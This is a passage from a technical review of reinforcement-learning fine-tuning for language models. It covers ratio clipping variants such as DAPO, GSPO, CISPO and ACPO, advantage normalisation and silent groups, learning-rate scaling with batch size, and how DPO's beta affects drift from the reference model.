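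Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, stayed stable without clipping for all 300 steps of the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates per answer. AdamW would cancel most of a uniform reduction, but not the change in relative weights. Removing the division lowers the advantage of a lone correct answer among eight from 2.65 to 1.75 times that of a correct answer in an evenly split group.

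Their own method does not use the ratio. It excludes any answer to which the current policy assigns an average log-probability above −0.15 per token, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 86%. It does this because moving a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the policy by a KL divergence of at least $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, which is large when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The method remained stable on Countdown with one update per batch. On maths, with four updates per batch, it averaged 26.0% on one model and 34.0% on another, against 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. Like PPO's clipping, the filter does not depend on the size of the advantage, so an answer that passes it can still produce an arbitrarily large gradient.

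### Raising the upper limit

A fixed limit on the ratio affects rare and common tokens differently. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its gradient stops. A token that starts above 83% can never reach the upper limit, since its probability can't exceed 100%. DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, to slow the loss of entropy and keep the policy's choices varied.

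In the SGD example, a higher limit gives a token with an advantage of 1 one more update, but a token with an advantage of 2.65 still exceeds the limit on its second update. Raising the limit therefore has the least effect on the largest advantages. Unlike the coefficient of an entropy bonus, the limit does not depend on the reward's unit. In *Magistral*, an entropy bonus with the same coefficient let entropy fall in training on maths but made it explode in training on maths and code. A higher upper limit worked better in both cases, though it still needed tuning. *Magistral* adjusted it between 1.26 and 1.28 while training the larger model, and used 1.3 for a smaller one whose answers varied less at the start.

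In *Part I*, Liu and colleagues took the post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them further on 5,000 maths problems, varying the upper clipping limit $\varepsilon$ from 0.20 to 0.32. The smaller model improved gradually as the limit rose and did best at 0.32. The larger one did best at 0.28, with no steady trend. The researchers suggest there may be a "scaling law" between the limit and performance in small models, but a single sweep on one small model is weak evidence for a law. Because 0.32 was also the highest value they tried, the optimum for that model may be higher.

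On base models, a higher clipping limit had little effect on entropy and reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues point to the low clipping rate and the base models' limited ability to explore. The clipping rate depends on the model, the learning rate and the number of updates, so the best limit for one training recipe may not suit another.

With a clipping threshold of 0.20, the clipped tokens were often connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, clipping was less frequent and mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

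*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a uniformly higher upper limit can be too imprecise because it allows more updates that raise entropy and more that lower it. Encouraging a token generally raises entropy if the token is more surprising than average, meaning that $-\log\pi_\theta$ exceeds the entropy, and lowers it otherwise. The paper's method therefore sets a higher limit for improbable tokens than for probable ones, and entropy rose steadily in the paper's runs with this change. DCPO uses a similar rule, with an upper limit on the ratio that grows roughly as one over the square root of the token's old probability.

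### One ratio for the whole answer

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) replaces the separate token ratios with a single ratio for the answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Clipping keeps or removes the whole answer, which matches GRPO's use of one advantage per answer. Increases and decreases in token probabilities partly cancel in the mean, so $s$ stays very close to 1 and the limits have to be narrow. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* uses limits 0.003 to 0.005 away from 1 for one model. An upper limit of 1.003 still allows the probability of a 500-token answer to grow by a factor of $1.003^{500}\approx4.5$.

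Setting such narrow limits requires knowing the typical size of an update. For a model already trained on another model's reasoning, whose ratios moved less, the same study used a lower clipping limit of 0.00007 instead of 0.003. The 0.003 limit would almost never have clipped that model's ratios.

CISPO, from the MiniMax team, limits the ratio's weight but, unlike PPO, keeps every token's gradient. The multiplier becomes $\operatorname{clip}(\rho)\,A$, with the clipped ratio treated as a constant when computing the gradient. A rare connective therefore keeps receiving updates after its ratio passes the limit. But because clipping never stops these updates, the total movement keeps growing with the advantage, the learning rate and the number of updates. In the SGD example, eight updates at an advantage of 2.65 would move the log-ratio by at least 1.06, compared with 0.265 under PPO. CISPO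 therefore depends more than PPO on advantages of a suitable size.

### A limit that widens with the advantage

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, from September 2026, argues that a larger advantage should buy more room. The argument uses the same result as DPO, with the advantage in place of the reward, the old policy in place of the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$:

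$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\propto e^{A(x,y)/\lambda}$$

so the ideal log-ratio increases in proportion to the advantage. The constant $\lambda$ has the same unit as the advantage. If every advantage were ten times larger, $\lambda$ would have to be ten times larger to give the same policy.

The practical rule avoids choosing $\lambda$. When $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the upper limit for correct answers is $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(k)$, with

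$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(k)=\varepsilon_{\text{low}}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,\frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

The clipping limit depends on the number of correct answers, so rescaling the advantages doesn't change it. The formula works only with right-or-wrong rewards, and it follows the theory loosely. The method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight, a lone correct answer has seven times the advantage of a correct answer in a group with seven correct. With the whole-answer limits of 0.003 and 0.005, however, its ratio can move only 1.5 times as far before it is clipped.

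On average, the rule improved only slightly on a fixed limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 37.9%, compared with 37.7% for GSPO with a fixed upper limit of 0.005. Accuracy rose from 16.2% to 17.9% on AIME 2024 but fell from 55.3% to 53.4% on AMC. The researchers expected this pattern because the rule favours problems the model rarely solves. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 23.0% to 24.1% in single runs.

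Another experiment tested the cause more directly by switching a GSPO run to the adaptive limit at step 600, when clipping became frequent. Compared with the fixed limit, this kept the ratios better correlated with the advantages, and the model continued to solve more problems in repeated attempts.

### Clipping the product of ratio and advantage

Another method from September 2026 makes the size of the advantage part of the clipping rule itself. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, call it Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO). It maximises

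$$J_{\text{ACPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t A_t,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha)\big]$$

The gradient is $\rho_t A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ if $|\rho_t A_t|\le\alpha$ and zero otherwise. A token whose advantage is large enough to push $|\rho_t A_t|$ above $\alpha$ therefore contributes no gradient, whereas capping the advantage alone before it enters the loss would keep the token with a smaller multiplier.

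The rule applies a limit when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, which PPO does not. It also removes PPO's lower limit on the ratio. As a token in a wrong answer becomes less probable, $|\rho A|$ shrinks, so the token's gradient fades gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

A token's ratio can rise to $\alpha/|A|$ before its gradient vanishes. The table compares this limit with other upper limits for correct answers in groups of eight. It uses GRPO's standardised advantages and $\alpha=3$, the value Huang and colleagues chose for groups of this size. The group-adaptive column uses that method's limits for token ratios, 0.2 and 0.28.

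| Correct answers in the group | Standardised advantage | DAPO | Group-adaptive | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 7.94 |

The two methods from September 2026 treat a lone correct answer in opposite ways. The group-adaptive rule gives it the widest clipping range, and ACPO gives it the narrowest. Huang and colleagues observed that the product $\rho A$ had a long positive tail on hard prompts and a long negative tail on easy ones, and they wanted training on both to behave as it does on prompts of medium difficulty. GRPO's standardisation would produce such tails by itself, because when one answer in a group differs from the rest, it gets the advantage of largest magnitude.

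### Why the threshold must follow the advantages

If a practitioner multiplies every standardised advantage by 10 and leaves $\alpha$ at 3, the smallest nonzero advantage in groups of eight becomes 3.8. On the first update, all ratios are 1, so every product of ratio and advantage exceeds the threshold. The policy gradient is therefore exactly zero and training never starts. AdamW can't correct this, because clipping acts before the optimiser. Under PPO's clipping rule, the same change would barely affect AdamW's steps.

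Dividing the advantages by 10 raises the limits in the table to 11, 30 and 79, so clipping almost disappears. A routine change such as dropping the division by the group's standard deviation also has an effect, lowering the advantages to 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125 and raising the limits to 3.4, 6 and 24. If the advantages are multiplied by $c$, $\alpha$ must also be multiplied by $c$ to keep the same rule. If the factor differs between groups, no single new threshold reproduces the old rule.

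### The second-moment result

Huang and colleagues prove that ACPO's gradients are no larger than PPO's in mean square, under two assumptions. Both rules must keep the same share of tokens, and the mean squared length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ must be the same constant for every combination of ratio and advantage. Writing $G_{\text{ACPO}}$ and $G_{\text{PPO}}$ for one token's gradient under each rule, they obtain

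$$\mathbb{E}\lVert G_{\text{ACPO}}\rVert^2\le\mathbb{E}\lVert G_{\text{PPO}}\rVert^2$$

The proof compares the tokens on which the rules differ. Those that only PPO keeps have $|\rho A|>\alpha$, and those that only ACPO keeps have $|\rho A|\le\alpha$. The two sets are the same size, so replacing the first with the second can't increase the mean square. The proof doesn't depend on the details of PPO's rule, so it holds for any rule based on the ratio and advantage that keeps the same share of tokens.

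A smaller mean square implies a lower variance if the two average gradients have the same length, which Huang and colleagues state as an extra assumption. Without that assumption, it does not necessarily mean less noise. Discarding the largest products could also shrink the useful signal, and if signal and noise shrank by the same factor, AdamW would cancel the reduction.

The assumption that the gradient's length is constant is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues derive that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores is close to zero when the token is almost certain, and much larger when it is rare. A token's ratio can exceed 1.2 only if its probability began below 83%, so the ratio and the gradient's length are not independent.

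Huang and colleagues also connect ACPO to policy mirror descent, a method that improves a policy in steps while penalising its distance from the previous one. They prove that a clipped version of this method converges, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$ over $N$ steps. When the advantages in a given situation are too large, the clipped version scales them all down by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. ACPO instead discards individual tokens and omits the distance penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

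### ACPO's measured gains

The experiments trained on about 17,400 maths problems with verifiable rewards, using AdamW and four updates per batch. The threshold was 3 for PPO and either 2 or 3 for GRPO. The baselines used the usual ratio limits, which were 0.8 and 1.2 for PPO and 0.8 and 1.28 for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, weighted by the number of problems in each.

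| Model | PPO → with ACPO | Gain | GRPO → with ACPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 → 50.0 | 1.6 | 51.2 → 52.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.3 → 59.7 | 2.4 | 60.6 → 62.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 → 69.4 | 2.7 | 70.0 → 70.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 → 71.3 | 4.0 | 70.6 → 71.4 | 0.8 |

The abstract reports a gain of 4 to 6 points for Qwen3-8B with PPO. The weighted gain was 4.0 points, and gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.3 to 6.8.

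All eight comparisons favour ACPO, but each score is the highest reached during training, chosen on the same benchmarks the table reports. Choosing scores this way raises all of them and favours whichever method's scores fluctuate more. The gains of 0.6 and 0.8 points over GRPO are also smaller than the differences between seeds in several of the trials on standardisation.

The larger gains over PPO may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with PPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it was never more accurate than before training. Huang and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but PPO's best score hardly changed. With ACPO at $10^{-6}$, the same model reached 60.6%.

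It is also unclear which part of the rule helps. For an advantage of 1, a threshold of 3 allows the ratio to triple, while PPO clips it at 1.2. Much of the benefit could therefore come from looser limits on ordinary tokens rather than from discarding extreme products. A PPO run with an upper limit of 3 and no lower limit would help separate these two effects.

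## Fixed learning rates when batch size or signal strength changes

Even at a fixed learning rate, such as $10^{-6}$, the useful part of each update can shrink during a run. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt agree more often, which weakens the signal that the learning rate multiplies. With right-or-wrong rewards, the signal weakens more slowly if the method divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a prompt's group. The coefficient of the prompt's update is σ with this division and σ² without it.

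| Correct answers out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient with division | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Coefficient without division | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

As the number of correct answers to the prompt rises from 4 to 7, the coefficient falls by a third with the division and by more than half without it. Under SGD, choosing a normaliser therefore also means choosing a learning-rate schedule. No single change in the learning rate makes the two schedules match, because without the division the rate would have to be twice as high at 4 correct answers and three times as high at 7.

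AdamW adjusts to the length of the whole gradient, including noise, but takes hundreds of updates to do so. Suppose the eight answers' gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions. With the division, the group's gradient is as long at 7 correct answers as at 4, so AdamW makes no adjustment and the useful part of the step falls by a third. Without the division, the gradient's length falls by a third and its useful part by 56%. Once AdamW has restored the length, the useful part is also down by a third. The division therefore matters mainly while AdamW is catching up, which can take longer than the run.

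### Silent groups in the average

Most losses average over every answer in the batch, including those with zero advantages. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that this scales the gradient by the share of answers with nonzero advantages. The paper's method, which stops some attempts partway through, cut the share of zero advantages from about 40% to 28% when training an agent on simulated household tasks. The share of nonzero advantages therefore rose from about 60% to 72%, which should have increased the gradient by a factor of 1.20, but the actual increase was a factor of 1.16.

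Silent groups also make the hidden schedule steeper than the coefficients of individual groups alone would make it. For a set of prompts with eight answers each, the table gives the average coefficient after the true success rate rises from 50% to 87.5%, as a share of its value at 50%.

| What enters the average | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, silent ones included | 53% | 44% |
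| Only mixed groups, after refilling the batch | 81% | 66% |

At a success rate of 87.5%, about a third of the groups give no signal. Including them lowers the average coefficient by about a third with either normaliser. Refilling the batch with mixed groups, as DAPO does, undoes much of the fading, so a run that refills takes larger steps late in training than one that doesn't. The second row assumes the replacement prompts have the same success rate as the others.

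Refilling requires extra sampling. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to judge image quality, reports that refilling reduced silent groups from 15.75% to zero but took 1.87 times as many sampled answers and about 40% more time. The model's correlation with human ratings rose by less than 0.01, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO. *LightningRL* (2026) reports a larger benefit for a language model that generates text by diffusion. Without refilling, the reward rose more slowly, levelled off lower and eventually collapsed. That method also discards near-ties, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of silent groups.

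With a batch-wide standard deviation, silent groups also change the scale of the other groups' advantages. If a share $f$ of the answers belongs to mixed groups, the zeros from the silent groups shrink the standard deviation of the centred rewards by a factor of $\sqrt f$, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining advantages by $1/\sqrt f$. The averaged gradient then shrinks by $\sqrt f$ instead of $f$. However, the largest multipliers go to the minibatches with the fewest informative answers, whose gradients are the noisiest. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models with 2 billion parameters, leaving the zeros out of the statistics worked best, and including them worked worse than not dividing at all.

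### Should the signal fade?

One argument for letting the signal fade comes from evolution strategies, which optimise a model without computing gradients. They add random changes to the parameters, score the changed models, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* calls the unnormalised version "self-annealing" because its updates shrink when the differences in reward shrink, a property that standardising the rewards removes.

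The experiments compared standardised and raw differences on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using two tasks and three seeds. When each update used two pairs of changed models, accuracy collapsed in all six combinations of model and task with standardised differences. With raw differences, accuracy improved in five combinations and collapsed in none.

A learning rate that was too high from the start could have caused the collapse, so the lost self-annealing may not be the main cause. Both versions used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. In the paper's measurements for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw differences in accuracy were typically about 0.13, so standardising made the first updates five to seven times larger. Standardising also subtracts the mean, so if both changes helped, the update moves away from the one that helped less. Neither problem carries over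 directly to GRPO with AdamW, because GRPO uses larger groups and AdamW largely cancels a constant factor.

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) makes a more direct case by deriving the largest step that guarantees progress on one prompt with verifiable rewards. This limit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate, and inversely proportional to the typical answer length. GRPO's step is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and Dr. GRPO's to $p(1-p)$. The table scales each quantity to 1 at a success rate of 50% and ignores answer length.

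| Success rate | Guaranteed safe step | GRPO's step | Dr. GRPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Near 100% accuracy, GRPO's step shrinks too slowly and ends up ten times as large, relative to the limit, as it was at 50%. For Dr. GRPO, this ratio never exceeds twice its starting value. Suk and Duan suggest that overshooting may explain why accuracy sometimes stops rising before it reaches 100%. Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make learning fail. They prove that steps too large for the answer length can make it fail, but they don't prove the same for the factor $1-p$. Their analysis also uses plain gradient steps, and their language-model experiments used only GRPO, so they didn't compare it with Dr. GRPO.

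The first row gives the best argument against letting the signal shrink as the variance falls. Variance is low both for prompts the policy has mastered and for prompts it almost never solves, but only the mastered ones give a reason to take smaller steps. Ge and colleagues prove that the length of a prompt's gradient is at most proportional to its reward variance. At a success rate of 1%, that limit is 4% of its value at 50%, so without the division a hard prompt contributes very little even though it has the most to gain. Their argument for dividing doesn't contradict Suk and Duan's, since each gives a condition under which a step is safe, and a step can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Together they favour taking large steps on hard prompts and small steps on easy ones, which no standard normaliser does.

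Shrinking advantages may not be enough to keep a long run stable either. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on maths with leave-one-out advantages, which involve no division, and ignored silent groups. With a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed near step 300. Its gradient norm had been rising, although the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data. The team concluded that noise had begun to dominate the gradient. In a standard bound for SGD, halving the learning rate roughly halves the progress per step but cuts the noise term to a quarter.

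A constant rate of $10^{-7}$ reduced the instability but would have slowed the early stages of training. The team instead kept the original rate at first, then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its starting value. They based the interval on the step at which answers suddenly lengthened, which was near step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only delayed it. At 8 billion parameters, answers lengthened near step 90 and an interval of 160 worked best. The team recommends an interval of 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen, based on only these two models. The results still suggest that the learning rate may need to fall even when the advantages already shrink on their own.

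### Why the learning rate depends on batch size

Batch size changes the balance between signal and noise without changing any advantage. Write $\bar g$ for the gradient an infinitely large batch would give, $V$ for the noise variance of one answer's gradient, and $B$ for the number of answers per update. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2=\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\frac VB$$

If noise dominates, the gradient's length is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$. AdamW divides by roughly this length, so the useful part of each step grows in proportion to $\eta\sqrt B$. A fixed number of answers provides only $1/B$ as many steps, which makes the useful movement per answer proportional to $\eta/\sqrt B$. Keeping it constant requires

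$$\eta\propto\sqrt B$$

SGD doesn't divide by the gradient's length, so its learning rate would have to grow in proportion to $B$ itself.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) of Tencent's Hunyuan team tested the square-root rule with GRPO and Adam in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,853 maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, taking eight answers per prompt and one update per batch. They varied the batch size from 64 to 4,096 prompts and scaled the learning rate from a baseline of $10^{-6}$ at 128 prompts. They sampled problems with success rates near 50% more often, and counted only the answers left after discarding silent groups.

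The curves of accuracy against the number of answers used nearly coincided for 64 to 1,024 prompts, but not for 2,048 and 4,096. The table shows what each run needed to reach 77% accuracy on two years of AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Prompts per batch | Learning rate (×10⁻⁶) | Updates | Answers (thousands) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 200 | 102 | 13.6 |
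| 128 | 1 | 120 | 123 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 123 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2 | 30 | 123 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 123 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 12 | 197 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 6 | 197 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not scaled | 1 | 100 | 205 | 16.9 |

Larger batches saved time because the hardware generates answers more efficiently when it produces many at once. With 1,024 prompts per batch, training took 29% less time than with 128. However, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 without changing the learning rate required 67% more answers and 42% more time.

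The 67% is approximate because the team evaluated the model only at intervals. The run with the unscaled rate reached the target after between 50% and 67% more answers than the reference. The run with the scaled rate reached it after between 0% and 33% more, and was at 76.7% at the point listed in the table as its finish. The unscaled run clearly needed more answers, as the formula predicts (about 41% more), but the evaluations were too infrequent to measure the exact difference.

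The gradient norms support the noise explanation. If gradients were pure noise, their norm plotted against batch size on logarithmic axes would have a slope of −0.5, and the Tencent team measured −0.468 from 64 to 1,024 prompts. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 cut the norm by 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise. By the formula above, the true gradient made up about 22% of the squared norm at 1,024 prompts, 35% at 2,048 and 52% at 4,096. The square-root rule assumes this share is negligible. At 2,048 prompts, the error from that assumption would account for about 25% more answers, but the measured increase was 60%, so something else probably contributed.

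Doubling the answers per prompt to 16 while halving the number of prompts gave similar curves, which suggests that the relevant batch size is the total number of answers. With PPO on a different model, the rule worked from 256 to 2,048 answers per batch and failed at 4,096. The policy's gradient norm fell as batch size grew (with a slope of −0.471), but the value function's hardly changed, so the value function may need a different rule. The largest batch size at which the rule works probably also depends on the task. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that GRPO needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks because its gradients were noisier.

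Silent groups add no information about the reward, so they make the batch effectively smaller. If 44% of a batch is silent and the loss has no other terms, the batch has the same signal-to-noise ratio as one 56% as large, and the square-root rule would lower the learning rate by 25%. A growing silent share is therefore a reason to lower the learning rate under AdamW, even though AdamW compensates for the smaller gradient.

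### Several updates per batch

The Tencent runs made one update per batch, but many recipes divide each batch into minibatches. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested the square-root rule with eight updates per batch. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, AdamW and right-or-wrong rewards, using batches of 512 to 8,192 answers.

With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the smallest batch, a batch of 4,096 needed 40% more answers than a batch of 512 to reach 15% accuracy. It needed 72% more at five times that learning rate and 134% more at ten times. The paper attributes the increase in answers needed to curvature. The rule preserves the total useful movement per answer, but a larger batch covers the distance in fewer, longer steps, which overshoot more. Overshooting could also explain the rest of the loss at 2,048 prompts in the Tencent study. As the learning rate rose, the batch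 size at which the loss of efficiency becomes large fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000, so a range of batch sizes that works at one learning rate may not work at another.

However, runs without ratio clipping failed after a similar number of answers at both batch sizes, between 30,000 and 50,000. This took 56 to 80 updates in runs with 4,096 answers per batch and 648 updates in a run with 512. Clipping made the small-batch runs last roughly twice as long and helped the large-batch runs more. At the two higher learning rates, the large-batch runs learned more slowly but finished with higher accuracy because the small-batch runs eventually deteriorated. *Two Clocks* therefore recommends starting with a small batch and switching to a large one before training becomes unstable. This approach performed nearly as well as the best fixed batch size while generating three-quarters of the answers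 in large batches.

### Current guidance

Published recipes agree more on the size of the learning rate than on its schedule.

| Source | Learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) | Tuned for each starting model and optimiser | Constant, with no warm-up |
| *PAIR* (2026) | $3\times10^{-7}$ | Constant after a warm-up over 5% of training |
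| *Two Clocks* | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ at the smallest batch | Constant after a short warm-up, repeated when the batch size changes |
| *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) | Chosen from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for each model | Cosine decay, which lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve |
| *Beyond Precision* | $10^{-6}$ | Halved at intervals set by answer length |

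*PAIR* tested cosine decay and found no consistent benefit, though its learning rate was already low. A decay schedule also requires knowing how long the run will be. *Beyond Precision* found that training on a quarter of the problems did not make the collapse happen earlier, so the number of passes over the data is a poor guide to when to lower the learning rate.

Tuning the learning rate has been shown to have a larger effect than any of these schedules. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), GRPO's best score ranged from 8.6% to 18.9% depending on the learning rate, and $1.2\times10^{-6}$ worked best. The same paper compared batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256 at a single learning rate and found that smaller batches did better. The square-root rule predicts this result when the learning rate isn't scaled with batch size, so the comparison doesn't show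 that small batches are inherently better.

None of these recipes adjusts the learning rate or its schedule for the normaliser. The *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs* paper trains with the losses of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO but describes tuning the rate for each model, not for each loss. This is defensible at the start of a run with AdamW, which cancels a constant difference in scale, but it ignores how the normaliser, the silent groups and any refilling change the signal later. Ge and colleagues did tune the rate separately for each way of dividing, but they held each rate constant, so the implicit schedules created by the normalisers still differed.

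## The scale parameter in direct preference losses

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it has no rewards or advantages to standardise. The coefficient β sets the scale of its signal instead. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where Δ is the policy's margin over the reference model and σ is the logistic function (as it is throughout this section). Since $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, the gradient with respect to the margin is

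$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\sigma(\beta\Delta)}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The β in front of the logistic function scales the gradient with respect to the margin Δ, and the β inside it sets how large the margin must grow before the gradient shrinks. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so Δ is 0 and the gradient is −β/2. The gradient falls to a tenth of that when βΔ reaches 2.94, which is a margin of 29 at β = 0.1 and 294 at β = 0.01. The smaller β therefore starts with a gradient ten times weaker, but the margin must grow ten times larger before the gradient shrinks by the same proportion.

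Practitioners usually think of β as a limit on drift, with a smaller β letting the policy move further from the reference model. This is correct for the policy that minimises the loss. If labellers prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the loss on that pair is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=0.9$, which gives a margin Δ of about 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. But a training run may stop long before it reaches that margin, and how far it gets depends partly on the factor of β that multiplies the gradient.

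### Drift that peaks at an intermediate β

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured this with plain SGD. Kruzhilov used LoRA to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for six epochs on HelpSteer3, a set of about 36,000 human comparisons, with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β, as the formula predicts.

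In the main comparison of four β values, drift from the reference model was largest at β = 0.002, where the KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and only 0.04 at β = 0.0005. In a denser sweep, drift peaked at a slightly higher β, between 0.0025 and 0.003.

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
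| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Above the peak, a smaller β does permit more drift. Below it, the relationship reverses.

### The dead zone and the peak

To explain the curve, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. This one number lumps together the noise in SGD's updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

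$$\Delta^*=\frac1\beta\log\!\left(\frac\beta\tau-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

The gradient is never larger than its starting value of β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the gradient is no larger than the tolerance from the first step and the policy does not move, so Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The margin $\Delta^*$ is largest where its derivative with respect to β is zero. With $v=\beta/\tau-1$, this condition becomes $\log v=1+1/v$, which gives $v\approx3.6$, or β ≈ 4.6τ. For much larger β, the margin shrinks roughly as $\log(\beta/\tau)/\beta$.

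The measured peak implies that τ is about 0.0006, and fitting the whole curve of mean margins gives nearly the same value. Both estimates come from one sweep, so their agreement supports the shape of the formula but is not an independent test of it. The formula predicts a margin of about 430 at the peak, where the measured mean was 152, though it describes a single pair rather than an average over many. The dead zone should also extend to β = 0.0012, but the policy still drifted by 0.35 nats per token at β = 0.001.

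Slow training explains the margins at the two smallest values of β better than a threshold does. Each SGD step raises the margin Δ by about $\eta g^2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. While βΔ is small, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ stays near ½, so the margin after the whole run is about $\tfrac12 g^2H\beta$, where $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With Kruzhilov's values of 250 for $g$ and 0.91 for $H$, this gives 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. The measured margins were 16 and 28. Both margins would probably have kept growing in longer runs.

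A limited run produces a peak even without a tolerance. If $g$ stays constant, adding up the steps gives

$$\beta\Delta+e^{\beta\Delta}-1=g^2H\beta^2$$

and the margin is largest where βΔ = 2. That puts the peak at β ≈ 0.012, about four times too high, partly because $g$ grew during training. Neither model fits the whole curve. But in both, the peak's position depends on the training set-up, so 0.003 is not a general constant of DPO. A lower learning rate moves it to a larger β, in Kruzhilov's model because τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate when the noise level is fixed.

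### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, though the first policy has moved twice as far. When β is very small, the loss stays close to its starting value of log 2, or 0.693. A margin of 10 lowers it to only 0.688 at β = 0.001, but to 0.313 at β = 0.1.

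Kruzhilov shows how misleading this can be with two SGD settings, each run with four seeds on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and the other used β = 0.02 with half that learning rate, so the product of β and the learning rate was the same. From the first epoch on, their validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005.

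| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
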